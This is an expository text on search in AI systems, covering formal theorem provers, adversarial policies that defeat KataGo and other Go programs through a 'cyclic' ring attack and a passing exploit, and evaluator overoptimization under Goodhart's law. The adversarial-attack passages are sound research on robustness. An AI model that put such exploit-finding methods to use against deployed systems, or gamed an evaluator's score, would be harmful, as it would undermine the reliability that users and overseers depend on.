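| Theorems | Searches per theorem | Trained on human proofs only | With online training |
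|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, statements available in training | 32 | 65.4% | 81.2% |
| Metamath, unseen | 8 | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Metamath, unseen | 32 | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| miniF2F, statements available in training | 64 | 38.5% | 58.6% |
| miniF2F, unseen | 64 | 35.3% | 41.0% |

In the rows marked "available in training", the system could practise on the statements but never saw human proofs of them. The 58.6% also counts every problem the system proved at least once during training, so it reflects far more than 64 attempts. The rows for unseen theorems are therefore a fairer measure of how well the network generalises. For those theorems, online training added about 10 percentage points on Metamath and 6 on miniF2F. The miniF2F gain required 1,360 days of GPU time for training, compared with 50 for the version trained on human proofs.

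Continued training, not just more attempts, produced the gains on the practised theorems. In a smaller experiment on Metamath, a network that was never updated levelled off at 66%, while one that kept learning passed 74% after a week with the same number of attempts. The difference was even larger on the identities, where a network trained on randomly generated theorems never got above 36%, while online training on the identities themselves brought the total to 91.3%. The system also found shorter proofs as it improved. Its first proof that sin(2π + x) = sin(x) took 353 steps, and its best took 69.

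These scores are now far behind the best systems. According to *Formal Conjectures*, provers routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F.

### AlphaProof

HTPS was short of problems as well as computing power. Lample and colleagues expected that the available collections of formal theorems would not be enough in the long run and that progress would need some substitute for self-play. To get practice problems for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to turn ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements, and the model translated about a million of them (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

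AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Given a Lean statement, it searches over proof steps for a proof or a disproof. Whenever Lean verifies a proof, AlphaProof trains its language model on that proof, which helps it solve harder problems later. It worked through millions of problems in this way in the weeks before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) of July 2024.

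The checker makes this loop tolerant of bad translations. If the translator drops a condition and the Lean statement is false, a search that looks only for proofs will run until it exhausts its budget, while one that also looks for disproofs can stop when it finds one. If the statement is true but differs from the original, the policy can still learn from its proof, because the checker has verified that proof for the statement as written.

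People translated the six IMO problems into Lean by hand, because a faulty translation is not acceptable in a competition. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It had to find the answers as well as prove them correct. A separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

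Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded the solutions from DeepMind's systems and gave all four full marks. Each IMO problem is worth seven points, so the systems scored 28 out of 42, at the top of the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. Of the 609 human contestants, 58 reached gold. However, the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others.

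AlphaProof spent part of that time on further training. During the contest, it generated variations of the problem it was working on, tried to prove them and learned from the proofs it found, repeating this until it had a full solution. AlphaZero played its matches with a fixed network and used its time only to search. Google DeepMind's announcement gives no scores for AlphaProof without this extra training or without the search, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed.

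### Aristotle

A year later, a system from the company Harmonic, described in *Aristotle* (2025), solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, a gold-medal score. As with AlphaProof, people translated the problem statements by hand, a separate program handled geometry, and the other solutions had to pass Lean.

Aristotle's search resembles HTPS but uses a language model with more than 200 billion parameters as both policy and value model, and this model reasons in words before each tactic. It also computes priors differently, because a tactic can have several wordings, each with a low probability even if the tactic itself is likely. Aristotle samples tactics, groups those with the same effect, and uses each group's share of the samples as its prior. If four of eight samples have the same effect, that tactic gets a prior of 0.5. The search also merges positions that differ only superficially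 and samples more tactics as it continues.

Aristotle chooses the tactic with the most promising value, allowing for uncertainty. If that tactic leaves several subgoals, it works first on the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. If that subgoal is hopeless, this order reveals it before the search spends time on the easy ones. A subgoal with few visits has a very uncertain value, so its pessimistic estimate is low and the search visits it sooner. This reduces the risk, raised by Lample and colleagues, of neglecting a subgoal that only looks easy.

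For most goals, Aristotle can also try to prove the negation. In the example with 0 as the middle term, a proof that n + k ≤ 0 does not always hold would let the search abandon that line permanently. This ability also helps find people's mistakes. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on several chapters of a Lean companion to a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found four exercises that were false as written and gave a counterexample for each. It proved all the other exercises it received.

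Even a large search has trouble with a proof that takes hundreds of tactics, so Aristotle first looks for stepping stones:

1. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. It breaks this proof down into lemmas, which are smaller statements that build on one another.
3. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects any errors that Lean reports.
4. The tree search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved.
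5. If the theorem remains unproved, the language model sees which lemmas succeeded, writes new ones, and the process starts again.

Between attempts, Aristotle can retrain its model on records of its own searches, including those for the lemmas. Harmonic found that the retrained model solved some hard problems that the original could not with the same search budget. AlphaProof similarly trained during the contest, but on variations of the problem instead of lemmas and failed attempts.

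Harmonic has since moved beyond mathematics. In October 2026, Soni reported in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that Aristotle could also verify C programs and chip designs.

### Where to look and what counts

In all these systems, a learned evaluator guides the search, but a proof must pass the checker to count. If the evaluator gives a false goal a value of 0.9, the search wastes time on that goal but produces no proof. When TS-LLM searched for chatbot replies, nothing checked the output after the evaluator scored it, so a string of disconnected phrases with a high value became the final answer.

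A good critic still helps the search prove more theorems. When Lample and colleagues replaced the critic in HTPS with a constant value of 0.5, the share of unseen Metamath theorems that the system proved fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. A critic can also make the search miss a proof it would otherwise have found, by rating the right steps so low that the search budget runs out first. The checker cannot detect this mistake because it can only confirm a proof or disproof that the search finds. If the search finds neither, it remains unknown whether the statement is true.

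The checker also lets systems use unreliable reasoning safely. While working on the fourth problem of the 2025 IMO, Aristotle wrote an informal argument that confused a sequence that decreases at some point with one that decreases at every step. A human grader or a PRM might have missed this, but the argument could not pass Lean in that form. Aristotle kept its main ideas and filled the gaps while writing the formal proof, so the draft's errors did not reach the result.

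This division also reduces what people have to read. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that once a proof passes Lean, a person only has to check that the statement and its definitions express the intended mathematics. For the longest proofs, machine checking is the only practical option. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. After running the checker, the organization that develops Lean declared its full confidence in the proof a day after its release. Several independent versions of the kernel exist, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect them all.

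A person still has to check the statement, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of a misformalization, a formal statement that does not match what its author meant. *Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 misformalizations so far. Its maintainers find many of them by running AlphaProof on the collection and inspecting proofs and disproofs that come too easily. Some of the results are real discoveries, though. For example, AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, resolved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

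## Do stronger language models still need a search tree to find proofs?

In the tree searches of AlphaProof and Aristotle, the language model mainly has to suggest the next tactic. By early 2026, general-purpose models could also write long Lean proofs, read Lean's error messages and repair their own mistakes. This made a simpler design possible, in which the model keeps editing one file until the proof checker accepts it. If this design works as well as tree search, the tree may have mattered mainly because earlier models were weak.

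### Four versions of AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) compares both designs. Its system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change. For a yes-or-no question, the system may also choose the answer. A file that compiles but still has gaps is called a sketch.

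In the basic agent, several copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro work on the theorem independently. Each copy, or prover, works in episodes. In each episode it edits its sketch piece by piece, and Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any errors. If gaps remain at the end, the prover adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode continues from that sketch. All provers stop as soon as one has a complete proof. The basic agent has no value model and no search tree.

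This loop can be extended in two ways. First, a prover can call AlphaProof to fill the gaps in its sketch. AlphaProof runs its tree search on each gap, typically for at most 400 simulations, and returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Unlike at the 2024 IMO, it does not train on variations of the problem. Second, provers can build on each other's work through a shared database of sketches.

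| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares a database of sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No |
| Basic with AlphaProof | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

An example run on Erdős problem 125 shows how the language model, Gemini, and AlphaProof divide the work. The problem concerns two sets of numbers, those written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those written with only these digits in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the whole numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. Gemini set the answer to "no" and wrote a sketch with several unproved lemmas. AlphaProof proved all but one of them in ten minutes. Gemini split the remaining lemma into three simpler ones, which AlphaProof proved in under three minutes.

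### Choosing which sketch to extend

A proof checker does not score unfinished proofs, so the full agent uses a cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to tell promising sketches from poor ones. This rater reads seven sketches at a time and ranks them from best to worst. It is instructed to consider the overall strategy first, then the quality of the gaps. A sketch may leave out routine steps but not the central idea, and the rater should not mark it down just because AlphaProof failed to fill a gap.

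The system then looks for numbers that explain all the rankings so far. Each sketch has a strength λ, and its chance of coming first in a group is its λ divided by the sum of everyone's λ. If one sketch has a strength of 2 and the six others have a strength of 1, its chance is 2/8, or 25%. The estimated strength becomes an Elo score:

Elo = 1200 + 400 × log₁₀ λ

Doubling a sketch's strength adds about 120 points to its Elo rating. These ratings come from a language model's judgments, whereas AlphaGo Zero's came from games with definite results. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that some highly rated sketches had serious flaws.

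To choose a sketch for the next episode, the system takes the 64 with the highest Elo scores, rescales those scores to a number q between 0 and 1, and calculates

score = q + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this sketch)

This is AlphaZero's PUCT rule without the prior. Suppose the 64 sketches have had 100 visits in total, and the best one has q = 1 and 20 visits. Its score is 1.10. A new sketch with q = 0.6 and no visits scores 2.6, so the system tries it first. After four visits, the new sketch's score falls to about 1.0, and the best one again has the higher score.

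Unlike MCTS, Nexus has no backup phase, so a sketch's Elo score depends only on how the raters rank that sketch, not on how later versions of it do. A prover also gets feedback from AlphaProof's attempts on two other sketches, so it can combine ideas from separate lines of work. The database is therefore more like a shared pool than a tree. AlphaZero-style tree search happens only inside AlphaProof.

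### What the extra machinery added

Google DeepMind ran the full agent on all 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems in *Formal Conjectures* as of early February 2026. The agent proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine dated from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

When the researchers planned the work, simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems, so they chose the full agent. They later ran the other agents on the nine solved Erdős problems and were surprised that the basic agent also solved all nine.

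They then compared costs on six of the problems. The full agent was 2 to 5 times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other four. Giving the basic agent access to AlphaProof saved money on problem 125 and one other, but made little difference on the remaining four.

The choice of language model mattered most. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 hours on a specialized chip for each. The basic agent also solved none when either of two smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a further run, one of the smaller models could call AlphaProof and still solved none, so adding tree search did not make up for the weaker model.

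The database helped only when several provers shared it. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent with a single prover drawing sketches from the database, it did worse than the basic agent, whose provers continue from their latest sketch, so choosing sketches by the PUCT-like formula was no advantage in itself. Three or six provers were more efficient than ten on the easier problems but did no better on the hardest ones.

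This comparison is biased because it uses only the nine problems the full agent had already solved. The basic agent never ran on the other 344, so the comparison could not find a problem that only the basic agent can solve. It shows that the basic agent can reproduce these successes, but not which agent would solve more problems if both ran on the full list. The reported costs also leave out what the full agent spent on the 344 problems it failed to solve.

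### h1, a loop with better tools

In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple loop could find proofs when given a better connection to Lean. They started from the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They suspected that this also applied to hand-designed procedures for finding proofs, which often look good only because they are compared with a poor version of the simple loop.

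In h1, the language model edits a single Lean file, which Lean compiles after each edit. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof, but h1 doesn't prescribe when it does so or how it divides up the problem. When the model submits its work or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a second call to a language model writes notes on what has and hasn't worked, and the model continues with these notes and the same file. This repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

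In the most direct comparison with Nexus, Moalla and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made 16 attempts at each of the six Erdős problems for which Tsoukalas and colleagues compared costs in detail. The model came out three months before the Nexus proofs, so its training data could not have included them.

| System | What counts as one try | Success, five problems | Mean cost of a successful try | Success, all six problems |
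|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | One long attempt | 82.5% | $121 | 68.8% |
| Nexus, basic | Three attempts | 75.4% | $191 | 63.4% |
| Nexus, full | One attempt with ten provers | 76.0% | $317 | 71.7% |

On five of the problems, h1 succeeded more often than the full agent (66 of 80 attempts against 38 of 50), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. It also cost less than half as much, and the full agent's $317 excludes AlphaProof's computing. The difference in cost is much larger than the difference in success rates, although costs vary a lot between attempts.

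The ranking reverses on the sixth problem, 125. The full Nexus agent solved it in five of its ten attempts, while all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out and could not recover. With three attempts per problem, h1 still reaches 79.7% over all six because it does so well on the other five.

These costs include only successful attempts, which can make an unreliable method look cheap. Suppose a method succeeds half the time, and a success costs $100 while a failure costs $300. Counting only successes gives a cost of $100 per proof, but a user would spend $400 per proof on average. For h1, including failed attempts raises the cost on the five problems only from $121 to $138. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not publish the cost of failed attempts, so Nexus's costs cannot be corrected in the same way.

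### Results on larger sets of problems

PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 in a single run each, at an average cost of $9.17. It solved the other two with eight more attempts at each, one problem after its Lean statement was corrected, and the extra attempts raised the average cost to $17.86. Aleph Prover, a specialized system, also solved all 672, at about $74 per problem. Scores this close to the maximum no longer show which method is more capable, but h1's simple loop costs less.

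*Formal Conjectures* provides a harder test, a fixed set of 100 statements with known solutions. Only 50 are research results, and the rest are mostly checks on definitions, with a few textbook theorems. AlphaProof's tree search proved an average of 43.1% of the set with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000, so 16 times as much search added 5.6 percentage points.

With the inexpensive open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 passed AlphaProof's score at a spending limit of about 30 cents per problem and reached 64 at a limit of $4.89. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 solved 66 at a limit of $25 per problem, the same number as a development version of Nexus that used that model with a limit of $100. h1 solved 73 with Gemini at a limit of $150, and 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AlphaProof has only 3 billion parameters, so its lower score partly reflects a smaller model and not just a different way of searching. The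 comparison with Nexus is better evidence against the extra machinery because both systems use the same model.

*OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests another simple loop, built at the research group Epoch AI, on the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures. With Claude Opus 4.8, the loop resolved 147 of them (144 under a stricter checking program), while the full Nexus agent resolved 44. The loop cost about $10 per resolved conjecture on average, which matches the Nexus developers' rough estimate for their agent. But Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and people had reviewed the statements of the 44 conjectures Nexus resolved, whereas Adamczewski did not review those of the newly resolved ones.

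Adamczewski also tested a more elaborate agent using the same model on a random subset of 100 conjectures. This agent could delegate work to subagents, store notes and keep a to-do list, but it did no better than the simple loop. Each tenfold increase in spending, however, improved results by roughly ten percentage points.

### Search inside a single attempt

A simple loop still involves a kind of search. The model tries an approach, Lean reports where it fails, and the model repairs it or starts again. DeepSeek-R1 also backtracks within a single attempt, but it has to detect its own mistakes without Lean's error reports.

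The feedback makes a large difference. On the 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% when it had to write each proof in one go and 68% when it could use Lean while working. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with independent sampling on one problem from the 2025 Putnam. The system produced a formal proof after five rounds of writing, checking and revising an informal solution, while ten independent solutions did not lead to a proof. This is only one problem, but it shows a limitation of independent sampling, where the model cannot use the mistakes in one attempt to improve the next.

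How well a loop works depends heavily on its design. Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems in h1 and in AxProverBase, an earlier simple loop, with a limit of $20 per problem. The model solved 69 problems in h1 and 18 in AxProverBase. In AxProverBase, the model rewrites the whole proof after every round of feedback, and 42% of failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. In h1, the model makes small edits to a file that already imports the whole library.

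How often h1 condenses its work into notes also matters. With the same model and problems, it solved 50 when it did this after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it waited up to 200 turns. Condensing too often discards useful detail and makes the model start afresh too many times, while condensing too rarely leaves it working in a long text, where its performance declines. So h1 also contains a good deal of human design, but in its tools and record of progress instead of the order in which to explore a proof.

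### A substitute for ability, or help with the hardest problems?

Search trees may have made up for what earlier models could not do. HTPS and AlphaProof needed a tree because their models proposed single tactics and could not plan a long proof. A model that can plan, write lemmas and learn from errors can do much of what the tree did. The Erdős results fit this explanation well, since a stronger model in a plain loop solved all nine problems, while AlphaProof alone and the smaller models solved none.

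Other hand-designed procedures have lost their advantage in the same way. Liu and colleagues solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam using Claude Opus 4.5, with help from Google and OpenAI models. Their system repeatedly got stuck on one lemma in problem A5, so they built a special workflow that gave the lemma to a separate agent with a hint from GPT-5.2, and they budgeted about $1,000 for the problem. In h1, GPT-5.2 by itself solved all 12 problems, and A5 cost $82.

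The other reading is that structured search still helps where the model is close to its limit. Problem 125 is the best evidence for this. A group of ten basic Nexus provers solved it in one of ten tries, while the full agent, also with ten provers, solved it in five of ten. Both use the same language model and number of provers, so the difference should come from AlphaProof and the shared database, though ten tries each is a small sample. The timeouts in h1 add little evidence, because Moalla and colleagues attribute them to the connection with Lean, and nobody knows whether the model would have found a proof without them.

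A theorem in group theory gives similar evidence. MerLean, a system that repeatedly breaks a theorem into smaller lemmas, proved it with Claude Opus 4.7 in a little over three hours. Eleven attempts by h1 with the same model failed, at a combined cost of $6,000. But h1 proved it with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 707 problems on which Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with a specialized system, they count only two, this theorem and problem 125, that the specialized system solved and h1 with a comparable model did not.

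Both readings can be true if extra structure helps most with problems slightly too hard for the model alone, and if each new model changes which problems those are. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the full agent's advantage to shrink as language models improve. The evidence for a lasting advantage is mostly about dividing up and sharing work, which does not require a tree. The largest projects have to divide up and share work anyway, because their proofs do not fit into one file. Moalla and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours.

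A fair test would give both designs the same new model and a list of open problems chosen independently of both. In the closest attempt so far, Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 statements listed as open in *Formal Conjectures*, and it settled eight, including a variant of Erdős problem 138. They did not run a structured search with the same model on those statements, so it is unknown whether one would have settled more.

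## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

A poor evaluator slows a theorem prover, but the proof checker still rejects false proofs. A Go program has no such protection, because it must use its value estimates to choose moves long before the rules decide the game. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games, even though the new program plays at a beginner's level.

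*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open program that learns from self-play with MCTS, as AlphaZero does, but uses about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs. Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits per move, which roughly correspond to AlphaZero's simulations.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's whole group by filling its last liberty.

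### Training a program against one opponent

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) modified AlphaZero's training method to train a program specifically to beat KataGo. This program, the adversary, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, the victim, instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

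The researchers could run the victim's network on any position, but they did not use its internal weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary also used a tree search, with 600 visits per move. On the adversary's turns, the search followed a version of the PUCT rule. On the victim's turns, it sampled a move from the victim's policy, so it explored what KataGo was likely to play rather than what a good player would. This underestimates the strength of a victim that searches, but simulating the victim's full search at each of these turns would have taken far too much compute.

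A network with random weights loses almost every game against KataGo and learns little from them. The adversary therefore started against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the final version of KataGo playing without search, the researchers raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

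### The first attack used a scoring rule

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are hopelessly surrounded and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these games, almost all such stones stay on the board, and an area with stones of both colours counts as neither player's territory.

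The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, even though those stones kept most of its territory from counting. The adversary passed too and won. It won 99.9% of its games this way, after training with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

This attack deserves less weight because a little search defeats it. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and to zero when it used 32. Some people also objected that KataGo had simply followed human custom, but this objection is weaker because the researchers had switched off its features for human-style scoring and KataGo had practised under these computer rules.

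Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no moves left outside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. Training a new adversary against the patched version produced a different attack, which doesn't depend on the scoring rule and also works on KataGo without the patch.

### The ring

The new attack is known as the cyclic attack, because the victim's stones form a closed ring:

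1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks easy to contain.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

KataGo could usually save the ring if it captured the small group inside it or some of the stones outside in time. A Go expert on the team analysed one game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move and put its chance of winning above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might have found. In games like this one, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically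 stays above 99% until just before the adversary captures the ring.

KataGo's developer hypothesizes that the cause is double counting. The network may count a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, and if the network can't detect this, it counts the same liberties again. A ring with three liberties could then look as safe as one with six or nine. Wang and colleagues found that changing the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but barely affected the game, could change KataGo's evaluation dramatically. This shows that the ring shape matters, but not that double counting is the reason.

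| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear.

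### Who can beat whom

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a particular weakness and not through general skill.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both AlphaZero-style programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

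People were better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on the server, a version of KataGo, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. The attack does take skill, however. The online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares Pelrine's level to that of an international master in chess.

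### Why more search helped only partly

The averaging in MCTS does not help, because the network makes the same mistake in almost every position where the ring is still on the board. The search finds positions in which the loss is obvious only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture itself. The low values of those positions then begin to reduce the averages of the moves that led there.

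Wang and colleagues tested the effect of more search on ten games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits per move. In each game, an expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. At the original setting, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It chose a winning move in five with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

But the adversary can respond by setting longer traps. In games against an earlier adversary, KataGo lost the ring an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to win. After training against deeper search, the adversary beat KataGo at 10 million visits with traps that averaged 8.4 moves. If a search considered three options at every turn, it would have to examine nine times as many lines to look two moves further ahead. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost with a million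 visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08% of self-play training games from hand-chosen ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search, losing all 400 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

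Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) reported two more rounds of this contest in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network, again at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to the training, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another adversary, whose rings were larger and longer, and it won 75% of games. Training it took less than a tenth of the computation used to train the network it beat, even counting the earlier adversaries it was built on.

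Another attack, which does not use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones, apparently for nothing. KataGo then cannot recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but was much less effective above about 1,000 visits. The trap is only a few moves long, so a deeper search can avoid it.

For a more thorough defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The final victim lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Another new adversary, trained with only 5% of the victim's computation, won 81% at 512 visits. It won 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence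 made some attacks much harder to scale up. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

The last defence was a Go program that Tseng and colleagues trained with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. The programs known to be vulnerable used convolutional networks, or probably did. These networks build up features from small neighbourhoods of the board, which could make it hard to recognize a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

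On a small 11 × 11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that was lost for White. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Convolution therefore cannot fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same strengths and blind spots. As the transformer trained, it became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original adversary.

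| Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, network of May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is high mainly because the transformer had a short training run. The adversary's total also includes the original adversary's training, and the additional training against the transformer took less computation than training the transformer did.

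*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that the KataGo project began releasing in May 2024.

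### The features that define the failure

The error is systematic because it affects a whole type of position. Go programs have other known weaknesses, but many depend on an exact sequence of moves or disappear with more search. Wang and colleagues consider the ring unusual because it reliably wins games, works even against very deep search, and does not require a particular arrangement of stones. These properties also explain why a person could learn to use it.

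The second feature is that the program's high average strength hides the error. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play (outperforming people or strong programs) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position). Rings are rare in normal games, so a program can misjudge them badly and still beat every professional. The victim from the nine rounds of training was harder to attack than the original KataGo, but about 100 Elo points weaker in normal play.

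An optimizer also has to find the error. People had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before. Simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves near the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves, almost never beat the patched version. The successful adversary played about a million training games and was rewarded for beating KataGo, even with moves that would have been bad against any other opponent.

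Training a Go program against a known attack takes little compute and works well against that attack, but similar attacks still work. The rings in these attacks differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside. An amateur who knows how to answer one can answer practically all of them, whereas KataGo's networks learned to handle some versions and still lost to others.

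## Why can searching harder make the answer worse?

KataGo lost because an opponent steered it into positions that it evaluated incorrectly. Even without an opponent, more search can make a language model's answers to mathematics problems worse. Wei and colleagues warn that this can happen when an evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

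A search guided by an evaluator's score can go wrong in three ways. Random errors in the score can make the chosen answer look better than it is. The search can discard every partial solution that would have led to the right answer. It can also find rare wrong answers that the evaluator rates above right ones.

### Lucky scores

Suppose three solutions are equally good, and the evaluator's score for each is off by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the solution with the highest score, and that score is on average 0.85 too high because it is the one with the most positive error. With 30 solutions the excess is about 2.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that selection causes this overestimate even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

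The curse makes the winning score misleading, but it does not usually make the winning solution worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that is the sum of the true quality X and an independent error Z, both following normal distributions (bell curves). The expected quality of a solution with score s is then

average quality + (s − average score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

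where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error vary equally, a solution that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The noise halves the benefit of selection, but a higher score still means a better solution, so drawing more candidates still helps.

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it. If all the scores are equally noisy, this correction doesn't change their order, so the user gets the same answer with a more realistic score.

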